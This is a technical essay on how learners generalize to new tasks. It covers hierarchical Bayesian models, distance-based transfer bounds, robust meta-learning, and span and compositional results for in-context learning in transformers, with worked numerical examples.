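Research on human learning shows more clearly what extra levels can do. In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) wanted to explain how children learn so much from so few examples. They start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which we empty several bags of marbles from a large stack and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white. If we then draw one black marble from a new bag, we expect the rest of that bag to be black, because we learned from the earlier bags that each bag in the stack has a single colour. Kemp and colleagues call general knowledge of this kind an overhypothesis.

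In their model, each bag has its own mix of colours. The mixes come from a distribution with two parameters, α, which is small if each bag is nearly uniform in colour, and β, which is the average mix over the whole stack. They fix a prior distribution over α and β in advance. Bags correspond to tasks and the stack to an environment, so the prior over α and β is a prior over environments.

The model is given 20 marbles from each of 20 bags, half of which are all black and half all white. After one black marble from a new bag, it predicts that 99% of that bag is black. A version that cannot learn α and β predicts 75%, regardless of the marbles from the other bags.

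How much the model learns from 64 marbles depends on how they are spread across bags. It learns best that bags are uniform from two marbles from each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it learns a lot about those two bags but little about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learns nothing about uniformity, since a single marble cannot show whether a bag is mixed.

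The model can also handle something absent from its earlier data. If all the earlier bags were black or white and the new one yields a green marble, a learner who knows that bags are uniform will expect more green marbles. Children do something similar with shapes. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues model, 17-month-olds learned the names of four invented kinds of object from two examples of each, which had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks, the experimenters showed the children an object of a new kind and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three options. The children chose the one with the matching shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment.

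The model behaves in much the same way because Kemp and colleagues gave it ten possible shapes, more than appeared in training. They note that this assumes the model can recognise a new shape as a kind of shape. The model learned from the data that shape matters for names, and the modellers' assumption let it apply this to shapes that were not in the data.

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, found that an ideal learner can acquire abstract knowledge before it knows the specific cases. Their learner observes many small causal systems, each with four variables. It must infer which variables depend on which in each system, and which general laws all the systems obey. One correct law is that an outside intervention does not depend on anything within the system. There are 691 possible theories, each a combination of up to five laws.

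With 50 systems, the learner usually identified the correct theory from fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction". It happens because every system provides some evidence about the shared theory. By about 60 observations per system, the learner did as well on the individual systems as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. With only five systems, it learned the theory very slowly, even when the total number of observations was the same.

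In all these simulations, the systems obeyed one theory, which was on the learner's list. The results therefore show how quickly a learner can find a shared rule when one exists, but not whether the next system will obey it.

### Less information at higher levels

Goel and DeGroot proved a theorem in 1981 that seems to contradict the blessing of abstraction. As restated in *Hierarchical Models and Information Measures* (Cozzi, 2010), the theorem is that data never provide more information about parameters at a higher level of a hierarchical model than about those at a lower level. Information here means the divergence between the learner's beliefs about the parameters before and after seeing the data. The theorem holds for a broad class of divergences, including KL divergence.

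The reason is that the levels form a chain. The theory influences the data only through the individual systems, just as the stack influences the marbles only through the bags. Any information the data contain about the theory must therefore come from the information they contain about the systems. For average information, this is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory.

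The two results are compatible because the theorem compares amounts of information, while Goodman and colleagues measured how soon the learner found the right answer. The higher level has fewer unknowns, so settling it takes less information. To pick one of 691 equally likely theories, the learner needs log₂ 691, or about 9.4 bits. Picking one of the 543 possible structures for a system could take up to about 9.1 bits, so all 50 systems together could take up to 454 bits. Suppose the data provide 9 bits about the theory and 200 bits about the systems. The theorem holds, since 9 is less than 200, and the learner nearly knows the theory while still uncertain about most of the systems.

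Kemp and colleagues give a similar case with marbles. Their model is given two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs are mixed, five are all black and five all white. From these pairs it can estimate fairly well how varied the bags in this stack are, but its estimates of the contents of any particular bag remain uncertain.

The speed of abstract learning therefore depends on how many separate units share the rule. One example had 32 bags and the other had 50 systems. In the hospital example, the system could quickly learn how hospitals in one country differ if it had data from 200 of them. But it has only eight countries from which to learn how countries differ, and only one world from which to learn at the next level up. A learner that saw thousands of bags from one stack would learn a lot about that stack, but it would still have seen only one stack.

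Kemp and colleagues discuss the regress, asking what constraints allow a learner to acquire its constraints. They suggest adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough that it could plausibly be innate. They concede that every such model still assumes the prior at the top and the process by which each level generates the one below.

*The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) makes the same concession about scientific theories, but points out that the assumptions at the top can be much more general than those of a one-level model. In its curve-fitting example, the lowest level contains particular curves, the next specifies the highest power a curve may use, and the top offers a choice between polynomials and Fourier series, which are sums of waves. A scientist who starts at the top can use the data to decide whether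 the right curve is a straight line, instead of having to assume it. More general assumptions are more likely to be true of a new case, which is a good reason to add levels. But a scientist with a single data set has only one case from which to judge the assumption at the top.

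## Bounds that charge for the distance between old and new tasks

A bound can also allow old and new tasks to come from different sources. The training tasks come from one environment, P, the new tasks come from another, Q, and the bound adds a term that grows with the distance between the two. (P and Q are environments here, not the prior and the learned distribution of the PAC-Bayes bounds.) For our hundred hospitals in one country, such a bound would limit the error in a second country to the error in the first plus a term that grows with the difference between the countries. To use it, we need a way to measure that difference and some knowledge of it before deployment.

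### A distance between environments

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that grows with the distance between the training tasks and the new task. The bound applies to in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

The starting point is the Wasserstein distance between two tasks, D and D′. Each way of pairing examples from D with examples from D′ gives an average distance between partners, counting both the input and the correct output. The Wasserstein distance W(D, D′) is the smallest such average. Suppose two hospitals are identical except that a blood analyser at the second reads 0.01 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. If we pair each patient with the matching patient at the other hospital, partners differ by 0.01. No pairing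 does better, so the distance is 0.01.

The lifted Wasserstein distance applies the same idea to distributions over tasks. We pair tasks from P with tasks from Q, measure W between the two tasks in each pair, and again take the smallest average that any pairing gives. If every hospital in the second country matches one in the first except for its analyser, the lifted distance 𝕎(P, Q) is also 0.01.

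Let R_P(f) be the expected loss of a predictor f on tasks from P, and R_Q(f) its expected loss on tasks from Q. The theorem is

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ C · 𝕎(P, Q), with C = L_loss (L_f + √2 max(1, L_f)).

L_loss limits how fast the loss can change when the prediction or the correct answer changes. L_f limits how fast the prediction can change when the new input or the set of examples the model adapts from changes.

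The proof first compares one task with its partner. On the partner task, the model adapts from different examples, which changes the expected loss by at most L_loss L_f W(D, D′). We also test it on different inputs and correct answers, which changes the expected loss by at most a further L_loss √2 max(1, L_f) W(D, D′). The expected losses on the two tasks therefore differ by at most C times the distance between them. Averaging over the best pairing of tasks gives the theorem. The main version assumes the model adapts from the task's whole distribution, but Liu and colleagues prove the same inequality, with the same C, for a model that adapts from only k examples.

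Suppose the system predicts a risk score between 0 and 1 and its loss is the absolute error, so L_loss = 1. If L_f = 5, then C = 5 + 5√2, or about 12.1. The analyser that reads 0.01 higher adds 0.12 to the bound, so an error of 0.05 in the first country implies an error of at most 0.17 in the second. An analyser that reads 0.1 higher would add 1.2, which makes the bound vacuous because the error cannot exceed 1. The bound is vacuous for any distance above about 0.083.

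L_f could be much larger than 5. Liu and colleagues prove that an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a finite L_f, but their proof multiplies one factor for each layer. If each factor were 2, twelve layers would give about 4,000, and a distance of 0.0001 would be enough to make the bound vacuous. The network's real sensitivity may be far lower than the proof allows. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, which has a similar penalty for changed inputs only, suggests limiting sensitivity by restricting the network's weights and clipping its outputs. But a model that hardly responds to the examples in its input can learn little from them.

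The penalty also does not shrink with more data. Liu and colleagues bound how far the trained model falls short of the best available predictor for Q. Their bound has terms that shrink with more training tasks, more examples per training task and more examples from the new task, plus a fixed term, 2C · 𝕎(P, Q). With the numbers above and a distance of 0.01, the fixed term is 0.24.

### When the environments do not overlap

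The Wasserstein distance can be small even if P and Q have no task in common. Suppose each task is to predict y = bx for inputs x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The training slopes b are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98, all equally likely, and the new slopes are 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, also equally likely. If we pair each training slope with the new slope just above it, the outputs of the paired tasks differ by 0.005 on average, so the distance term in the bound is at most about 0.06 when C is 12.1. The theorem therefore covers tasks that had zero probability in training, provided they are close to training tasks.

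Two other common measures, total variation and KL divergence, don't take into account how close the tasks in P are to those in Q. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of tasks. When P and Q have no tasks in common, as with the slopes, total variation reaches its maximum of 1 and gives only the trivial bound for losses between 0 and 1. KL divergence is infinite in this case.

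Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, prove a bound that uses KL divergence. They have in mind cases such as a health app trained on one population of users and deployed in another. For losses between 0 and 1, as the number of training tasks and the data per task grow, their limit on the average gap between training loss and loss on new tasks tends to

√(KL(P‖Q)/2),

provided the learner's dependence on any single dataset or example fades. The divergence here compares the whole datasets that tasks from P and Q produce. At a divergence of 2 the charge alone reaches 1.

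The order of P and Q matters. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if training produces datasets that could never occur under Q, but it can be finite when Q includes tasks that never occur in training. Suppose 90% of the new tasks come from P and 10% are of a kind whose data P never produces. The divergence is then −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the penalty is 0.23. The penalty rises to 0.59 if half the tasks are of the new kind, reaches 1 at a share of about 86%, and is infinite if all of them are. This bound can therefore cover a mixture with a moderate share of unfamiliar tasks, but it gives no limit for an unfamiliar task alone.

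More data per task can increase this divergence, because a larger dataset shows more clearly which environment it came from. If the data in the earlier slope example had measurement noise, a few points might fit either environment, but thousands would reveal the slope.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* applies the same approach to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. It splits the divergence into three parts, for the starting situation, the effects of actions, and the rewards. An engineer can then see which part of a change increases the bound. Total variation has no comparable rule for splitting. However, each part of the divergence can be infinite. For example, the reward part is infinite if even one action always earned a reward of 1 in training and always earns 0 afterwards. To avoid infinite terms, the paper also studies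 the case in which the new tasks are a subset of the training tasks, but that excludes novel tasks.

### Training for the worst nearby environment

Another approach, distributionally robust meta-learning, accounts for the shift during training. The learner chooses a set of possible environments, often all those within some distance of P, and minimises its error in the worst of them. If Q is in the set, the error under Q is at most this worst-case error.

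In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) proposed an early version that minimises the error on the worst training task. This protects against any change in how common the training tasks are, because a weighted average of errors cannot exceed the largest error. Their theorem also covers a new task if its distribution is a mixture of the training tasks' distributions.

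In one experiment by Collins and colleagues, the learner had to fit sine waves from a few points, and each task consisted of waves with nearly the same amplitude. They trained on 95 tasks with small amplitudes and five with amplitudes near 5, then tested on 490 tasks across the whole range. The theorem does not cover the 390 tasks in between, because mixing two tasks does not produce a task halfway between them. For example, a mixture of waves of amplitude 1 and waves of amplitude 5 contains no waves of amplitude 3.

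The method still helped on the hardest tasks. With five points per wave, its mean squared error on the worst task was 2.82, compared with 3.89 for ordinary MAML. Its average error was slightly higher (1.09 compared with 1.02). In another experiment, the systems learned to distinguish 20 characters of an unfamiliar alphabet from one example of each. Robust training raised accuracy on the worst new alphabet from 49.7% to 58.4% and average accuracy from 67.6% to 74.3%. These alphabets were not mixtures of the training alphabets either, so the improvement is an experimental result that does not follow from the guarantee.

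Later methods are less extreme than preparing for a single worst task. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, minimise the average error over a chosen share of the worst tasks. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) describes this share as a distribution that changes as the model does. If the share is 10%, its average error is an upper bound on the average error in any environment where no kind of task is more than ten times as common as in training. (Bounds for priors over all computable tasks use a similar condition.) Because ten times zero is still zero, the 10% bound doesn't cover environments that include tasks with zero probability in training.

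Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, instead consider all environments within a radius ε of the training environment. They show how a wrong radius hurts performance in a simplified problem, where an agent searches for an unknown goal and returns to it once found. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, and half of them account for 99% of the training tasks. After a shift of 0.2 in total variation, that share could fall to 79%. In their model, an agent trained for exactly this shift then needs about 910 attempts on average to find the goal, while an agent trained for no shift, whose radius is too small, needs about 1,580. If no shift occurs, the first agent's radius is too large, and it needs about 765 attempts instead of the second agent's 600 or so because it spends more time on goals that rarely occur.

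Because the right radius is unknown in advance, Ajay and colleagues train several policies, each for a different radius. After deployment, an algorithm tries them on tasks from the new environment and gradually settles on the one that works best there. Since the information about the shift comes only from tasks drawn from Q, the method can't guarantee anything about the first of those tasks. It also assumes that Q stays fixed while the algorithm is choosing.

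### Knowing the distance in advance

The two-world proof shows why the distance between P and Q cannot be estimated from the training data, which are the same in both worlds. If the two versions of the new task are a distance d apart, at least one of them is d/2 or more from P. Assuming that Q is less than d/2 from P therefore rules out at least one of the worlds, which is how the Wasserstein bound avoids the proof's conclusion. But that assumption has to rest on something other than the training data.

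Such grounds sometimes exist. Suppose the only change is that hospitals replace their analysers, and the manufacturer has shown in laboratory tests that the new readings differ from the old by at most 0.01. The lifted distance is then at most 0.01, so we know before the system sees any new patients that the bound adds at most 0.12. This guarantee is useful, and its main assumption can be checked before deployment. We can't get a similar guarantee for a disease that no hospital has treated, because the distance depends on the correct diagnoses as well as the test results.

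We could also estimate the distance from a sample of tasks from Q, but this takes many tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, the lifted distance between an environment and a random sample of T tasks from it shrinks roughly as T^(−1/s), where s > 2 measures the environment's complexity. If s is 6, halving the distance takes 64 times as many tasks. With 1,000 tasks, T^(−1/6) is about 0.32, so two samples of that size could appear that far apart, up to a constant factor, even if P and Q were identical. At C = 12.1, the resulting penalty would make the bound vacuous.

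We also know each task only through its records, which adds another error to the distance estimate. With 20 measurements and one diagnosis per patient, this error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/21), where n is the number of records, though faster if the data have a simpler underlying structure. Measuring the system's error directly on tasks from Q with labelled test data is much easier and needs no distance term. As in the calculation for countries, 185 independent draws, in this case of tasks, bring the error term down to 0.1. Once we have labelled tasks from Q, estimating the distance is therefore of little use as a guarantee.

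The KL bounds have the same difficulty, since Jose and colleagues note that the environment distributions are generally unknown. They derive a training method from a high-probability version of their bound. The shift term does not depend on what the learner does, so the learner can minimise the bound without knowing the shift, but computing the bound's numerical value still requires that term. If some of the training tasks come from Q, the learner can give the tasks from P less weight, which reduces the shift term but makes the result depend more on the few tasks from Q.

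Without data from Q, we could base the radius on past shifts. Suppose we have measured how far eight other countries lie from the country where we trained the system, and we set the radius to the largest of these distances. If the next country is as likely as any of the eight to be the most distant, it has a one in nine chance of falling outside the radius. That condition holds if all nine countries are independent draws from one distribution, which the three-level model also assumes.

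## New tasks that share structure with the training tasks

A disease that none of our hundred hospitals has treated may still affect the same blood markers as familiar diseases, in a new combination. Bounds based on distance help only if the new task is close to the training tasks. If we assume that the new task combines the same components as the training tasks, a guarantee can cover tasks that are far from every training task and had probability zero in training. Researchers have proved such results for tasks that add components together and for tasks that apply them one after another.

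### Tasks in the span of the training tasks

Suppose a severity score is a weighted sum of 20 blood markers, and each disease has its own vector of weights w, so the correct score for a patient with markers x is w·x. Some of the training diseases act only through marker 1 and the others only through marker 2, with weights that vary from disease to disease. A new disease that acts through both markers had probability zero in training, but we can still make its weight vector by scaling and adding the weight vectors of the training diseases. The set of all vectors we can make this way is the span of the training tasks. A disease that acts through marker 3 is outside this span.

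Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* that a simple transformer can learn tasks anywhere in the span of the training tasks. Their model has one layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input. It learns a new task in context from m examples, then predicts the output for another input. The inputs are vectors of independent standard normal numbers. The weight vectors of each group of training tasks lie in an r-dimensional subspace, which is a line through the origin if r = 1 and a plane through the origin if r = 2.

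After training on long prompts, the best model of this type makes its prediction in three steps:

1. It multiplies the input of each example by its output and averages the results. With enough examples this average is close to the true weight vector w, because the components of the inputs are independent and have variance 1.
2. It projects the average onto the span of the training tasks, which removes any part that points in another direction.
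3. It multiplies what is left by the new input.

The projection reduces the number of examples needed because it removes random errors in directions that the training tasks never used. But if the new task is outside the span, the projection also removes part of the answer.

Suppose all the training tasks lie in one subspace, and the new tasks lie in a subspace tilted away from it by an angle θ. We can split w into a part of length |w| cos θ inside the training subspace and a part of length |w| sin θ at right angles to it. The model keeps the part inside and loses the rest, so its prediction is wrong by the product of the lost part and x. Since the components of x are independent with variance 1, the expected square of this error is the squared length of the lost part, |w|² sin²θ. The average of |w|² is r, because w has r independent components with variance 1 within its own subspace. The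 expected squared error is therefore

r sin²θ.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the error for a single training subspace is r sin²θ + σ², where σ² is the variance of the output noise, so the two results agree when there is no noise. For r = 2 and no noise, the error is 0.5 at 30 degrees and 2 at 90 degrees. A model that always predicted zero would also have an error of 2, so at 90 degrees the model learns nothing from the examples. The formula gives the error in the limit of unlimited examples, so adding more would not reduce it.

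Now suppose the training tasks come from two subspaces at right angles to each other, half from each. The model then projects onto the combined space of 2r dimensions, which contains every subspace tilted between the two. The projection removes no part of w, and the error approaches σ² at every angle. For finite prompts, Kwon and colleagues prove that the error is below σ² + δ if

m ≥ n > (2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1),

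where n is the number of examples per prompt during training. With r = 2, no noise and δ = 0.1, a little over 95 examples are enough. With K subspaces the 2 in the formula becomes K, so ten subspaces need about 400 examples. The training tasks do not have to come in separate groups. A single subspace of 2r dimensions that contained both would lead to the same projection.

Bounds based on probabilities cannot give this result. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, bounds the error on new tasks by the error on training tasks times the largest ratio between the new and old probability densities. When a new task combines two subspaces and each training task came from only one, this ratio is infinite.

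A learner still needs labelled data from the new task when the span condition holds, because both worlds of the two-world proof satisfy the condition. Reversing every label turns w into −w, which is in the same span. The condition mainly reduces the number of examples needed. With 20 inputs and no noise, ordinary least squares can recover any weight vector from 20 examples without any training tasks, while a learner that knows the correct ten-dimensional span needs only ten. However, the trained model can never correct errors outside the span, whereas least squares can.

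More varied training tasks enlarge the span, but they do not help with tasks outside it. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, tested a linear-attention model trained on two subspaces that together span q dimensions. For new tasks tilted out of this span by an angle θ, the error is q sin²θ + σ². With q = 10 and no noise, the error at 30 degrees is 2.5. A small GPT-2 trained from scratch on the same tasks matched the formula's errors, so the limit is not specific to linear attention. The 90-degree case also matches a 2025 experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager, in which transformers failed on weight vectors at right angles to all the training ones.

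### How varied the training tasks must be

In Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, each task is a weight vector of length 1, and so a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks come from a cap on this sphere, made up of every vector within an angle φ of a fixed direction. The cap is half the sphere when φ is 90 degrees and the whole sphere when φ is 180 degrees. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers, one for each φ from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. They then tested each transformer on new tasks at different distances from the centre of the cap, giving it 50 examples of each task and measuring its error.

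Models trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps had low error over the whole sphere, even at the pole opposite the cap. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees for models with two, three or ten layers. It rose to about 135 degrees when the outputs contained noise with variance 0.25, and also when the task was to classify inputs instead of predicting a number.

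The share of tasks in the cap does not explain the threshold. A 120-degree cap contains 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, but the threshold was about the same in both. The span condition does not explain it either. Even a 15-degree cap spans all ten dimensions, so if spanning were enough, a model trained on that cap should succeed across the whole sphere.

Narrow caps probably fail partly because they cover most directions only weakly. In a 15-degree cap, the nine directions at right angles to the centre together account for at most 6.7% of a vector's squared length, or less than 1% each on average. With unlimited examples in each prompt, linear attention could still learn to use these directions, but 50 examples may be too few. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derive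 the exact error of linear attention for any mismatch between the directions in which training tasks vary and those in which new tasks vary. From this they obtain a measure of alignment that also predicts how well nonlinear transformers perform. In their model, more diverse training tasks can lower or raise the error, depending on the alignment.

The number of training tasks matters as well as their variety. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, four for each combination of 12 cap widths and ten numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. The results fell into three regions:

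- With too few tasks, the models fitted their training data but failed on new tasks, even inside the cap.
- With enough tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded on new tasks inside it and failed outside.
- With enough tasks from a wide cap, they succeeded on both.

How wide the cap had to be depended on how many tasks it supplied.

### Why the ideal learner for the training tasks fails

The Bayes-optimal predictor, which is perfectly adapted to the training distribution, would fail outside the cap. It gives every weight vector in the cap equal prior probability, then averages the vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. Vectors outside the cap have prior probability zero, which no evidence can raise. At best, the predictor converges to the vector in the cap closest to the true one. If the cap extends 120 degrees from its center and the new task is 175 degrees from the center,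 the closest vector is 55 degrees from the true one. The expected squared error is then 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

The transformers trained on wide caps did much better there, with errors close to zero. They performed about as well as ordinary least squares, which treats all directions alike. Models trained on narrower caps behaved more like the Bayes-optimal predictor. They beat least squares on tasks inside the cap when examples were few, but failed on tasks outside it. As Goddard and colleagues point out, the transformers succeed outside the cap only because they do not fully match the optimal predictor for their training tasks.

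The same is true of the span result. An ideal Bayesian learner trained on two subspaces would use the examples to infer which of the two a new task came from. Suppose r is 2 and the new task is tilted 30 degrees from one subspace towards the other. Given many slightly noisy examples, this learner would use only the closer subspace and have an error of about 0.5, no better than a model trained only on that subspace. Linear attention avoids this mistake because it is too simple to select one subspace and can only project onto both together. The guarantee therefore depends on how the learner works as well as on the tasks, and a learner that does better on the training tasks may do worse on new ones.

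This makes it hard to extrapolate from the experiments. Training is designed to produce low error on the training tasks, and both least squares and the Bayes-optimal predictor achieve this on a wide cap when examples are plentiful. They behave differently outside the cap, and we can tell little from the training error about which of them a model resembles.

### Models that reuse familiar functions

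In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained three GPT-2 models from scratch, one on linear functions of 20 inputs, one on weighted sums of the squared inputs, and one on functions computed by small neural networks. Each model reached an error close to zero when given examples of a new function from the class it was trained on.

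On functions from another class, each model behaved as if the function belonged to the class it was trained on. With enough examples, its error approached the error from fitting a function from the training class to those examples. The models trained on linear and quadratic functions also had a peak in error at 20 examples. Linear regression typically has such a peak when the number of examples equals the number of inputs.

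The span condition explains much of this. Models succeed within a class because a new weight vector for a linear function is in the span of the old ones. But for standard normal inputs, the square of an input is uncorrelated with every input, so the best linear predictor of a quadratic function (here, a weighted sum of squares) is no better than a constant. The linear and quadratic functions are at right angles, like the subspaces at 90 degrees from which the linear attention model learned nothing. Wang and colleagues accept that models can learn new functions of a familiar type, but they object to the claim that models can learn new types of relationship between inputs and outputs.

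The span condition does not explain another of their experiments. They trained a model on all three classes together and tested it on the sum of a linear function and a quadratic one. This sum is in the span of the training functions, and a learner that combined the two classes could fit it given enough examples. But the model did only about as well as the best single-class model, which was trained on neural networks. On cubic functions and square roots, it also did about as well as the best single-class model.

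Wang and colleagues explain this as selection among familiar functions. They prove that when the training tasks form several clusters of linear functions, the examples shift a model's prediction towards the cluster that fits them better, provided that cluster's inputs also resemble the new ones. This is similar to how the ideal Bayesian learner chooses between subspaces.

In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GPT-2 did combine what it had learned. They trained it on multiples of three cosine curves, with only one curve in each prompt, and its error was negligible when they tested it on mixtures of all three. When they trained it on only one of the curves, the error grew as the mixture moved away from that curve. They found the same pattern with a set of polynomials.

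The span condition explains why transformers can learn new weight vectors and why those trained on linear functions cannot learn quadratic ones. It does not explain why, when both groups tested GPT-2 on sums of training functions, only one found that the model could combine them. A mixture of three cosine curves has three unknown coefficients, while a linear function plus a quadratic one has 40. This difference may matter, but neither experiment isolates its effect. A guarantee for large transformers would require proof that the model combines its training functions, which the theorem provides only for linear attention.

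Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how a task can look newer than it is. Language models can often sort sentences into classes with meaningless names such as "foo" and "bar", which they are unlikely to have seen as class names in training. Wang and colleagues built a similar task from a linear function followed by arbitrary labels. A model trained on enough different labels could handle labels it had never seen when the function was still linear. With new labels and a quadratic function, which required a new rule, it failed even though the correct label appeared among the examples.

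### Tasks built from familiar steps

Other tasks consist of steps applied in order. Suppose a program processes patient records in five steps, and each step has ten options, such as different unit conversions or rules for missing values. There are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible programs. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked how many of these tasks a learner must train on before it can learn any of the others from examples.

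With D options at each of T steps, there are D^T tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that about

D ln(100DT)

training tasks are enough for a suitable learner if they are independent, uniformly random choices from all D^T. For D = 10 and T = 5, this is 10 ln 5,000, or about 85 tasks out of 100,000. The probability of failure on a new task is at most 2%. The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task, and the examples must include the result of every step.

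During training, the learner identifies the options each task uses and lists them by step. For a new task, it goes through the steps in order and compares the examples with every option on that step's list. This works only if the lists are complete. The chance that n random tasks all miss a particular option at a particular step is (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−n/D). Since there are DT pairs of option and step, the chance that at least one pair is missing is less than DT e^(−n/D). Setting this bound to 1% gives n = D ln(100DT). The other 1% allows for mistakes in identifying the new task's options.

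Identifying the options takes at least 2 ln(100Tn)/c² examples from the new task, where c measures how easy it is to tell two options apart. If c is 0.5, a learner with five steps and 86 training tasks needs about 86 examples. The structure greatly reduces the number of training tasks needed, but as with the span condition, the learner still needs labelled data from the new task.

Random sampling matters only because it makes the lists complete. The proof works for any set of training tasks in which every option occurs at every step. Ten tasks would therefore be enough if one used the first option at every step, another used the second at every step, and so on. But if the training set consisted of all 90,000 tasks that don't use option 7 at step 3, the learner would have no way to identify option 7 at that step.

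### The role of intermediate steps

Whether a task has familiar parts can depend on how the model writes its answer. Abedsoltan and colleagues illustrate this with parity. The input is a string of d bits, and k secret positions define the task. The correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the secret positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. With d = 10 and k = 2, there are 45 tasks, one for each pair of positions.

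If the model outputs only the final answer, each task is a single step with 45 options, and knowing some of them does not help with the others. In experiments, transformers trained this way did only slightly better than guessing on held-out tasks, no matter how many other tasks they had trained on. With chain-of-thought, the model writes intermediate results before its answer, in this case the parity of the first secret position, then of the first two, and so on. Each step adds one position to the running parity, so it has only d options. Transformers trained with these steps became nearly perfect on held-out tasks as the number of training tasks grew.

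The number of training tasks needed hardly depended on the number of steps. With 15 bits, about 122 training tasks gave more than 95% accuracy on the remaining tasks, whether there were 455 tasks in total (k = 3) or 6,435 (k = 7). Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the next secret position from the network's internal activity, which were right 91% to 100% of the time. This suggests that the transformer identifies each part and then applies it, as the theoretical learner does.

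The theorem fits less well when the individual steps are hard. When the task was to translate a word through a chain of languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the chain's length, not its logarithm. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate along the chain. Their theorem does not account for this because it assumes unlimited training examples.

### Missing parts and missing combinations

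Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the effect of badly chosen training tasks using parity with ten bits and three secret positions, listed in increasing order. There are 120 such tasks. In one experiment they removed the 20 tasks whose second secret position was 5. After training on the other 100, the model scored 45.6% on the missing tasks, about the same as guessing. In another experiment they removed the eight tasks whose secret positions included both 4 and 6, and the model scored 96.2% on those.

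We would expect this difference from the theorem. When 4 and 6 never occurred together, training still included each of them at every step where the model would need it. When 5 never came second, training left out one of the options for step two. Training did include 5 as the first and third secret position, but for this transformer, using bit 5 at step two was a different part from using it at step one. An engineer who listed the parts by function alone, ignoring their place in the sequence, would have wrongly concluded that the training tasks covered all of them.

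Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested models on sequences of simple functions, including text operations such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. They varied how often each function appeared at each position, and how often each pair of functions appeared side by side, in training and in testing. Accuracy fell steadily as the training and test frequencies diverged, even for models that learned the intermediate results. A part that rarely occurs in some position may therefore be a problem in practice, although the theorem requires only a single occurrence, given unlimited data.

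Pruthi and colleagues also found that many apparent successes did not involve new tasks. Two different sequences of functions can give the same result. For example, if the most frequent letter in a word is a vowel, we can find that letter before or after removing the consonants. Models trained only on final outputs did well on new sequences that gave the same results as a training sequence. When the researchers removed this overlap, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. A sequence can thus have probability zero in training even though the relationship between its inputs and outputs is familiar. They argue that benchmarks should count a task as new only if that relationship is new.

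*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) shows how a model can carry out a long task that had probability zero in pretraining. Like the Bayes-optimal predictor outside its cap, a model that infers the task from examples can never select such a task as a whole. But if someone supplies a plan that divides the task into familiar subtasks, the model can select each subtask separately. The errors add up, so if each of 20 steps has at most a 1% chance of failing, the whole task has at most a 20% chance of failing. A single unfamiliar or unstable step can spoil the result even if the model performs all the others well. The analysis takes the plan as given and does not cover how to find one, which may be the hardest part of an unprecedented task.

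### What we need to know about the new task

When tasks share structure, new and old tasks need only have the same span or the same parts, rather than come from the same distribution. The training tasks don't have to be drawn at random, and the new task can be one that had probability zero. A few dozen tasks can stand in for 100,000.

We can check part of the new requirement before deployment. If we know the weight vectors of the training tasks, we can compute their span. If we have a list of options, we can count how often each one occurs at each step. But these checks cover only the training tasks, so they cannot show that the new disease acts only through the markers we have covered, or that the new program uses only options on the list.

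If that assumption is wrong, for instance because the new program uses an eleventh option at step three, the two-world proof applies again, and no learner is guaranteed to do well without examples. Even with examples, a learner may fail. The learner in the composition theorem chooses only among the options it found in training, so it would pick one of the ten known options however many examples it received. A more flexible learner could add an eleventh option, but the theorem gives no upper limit on how many examples it would need.

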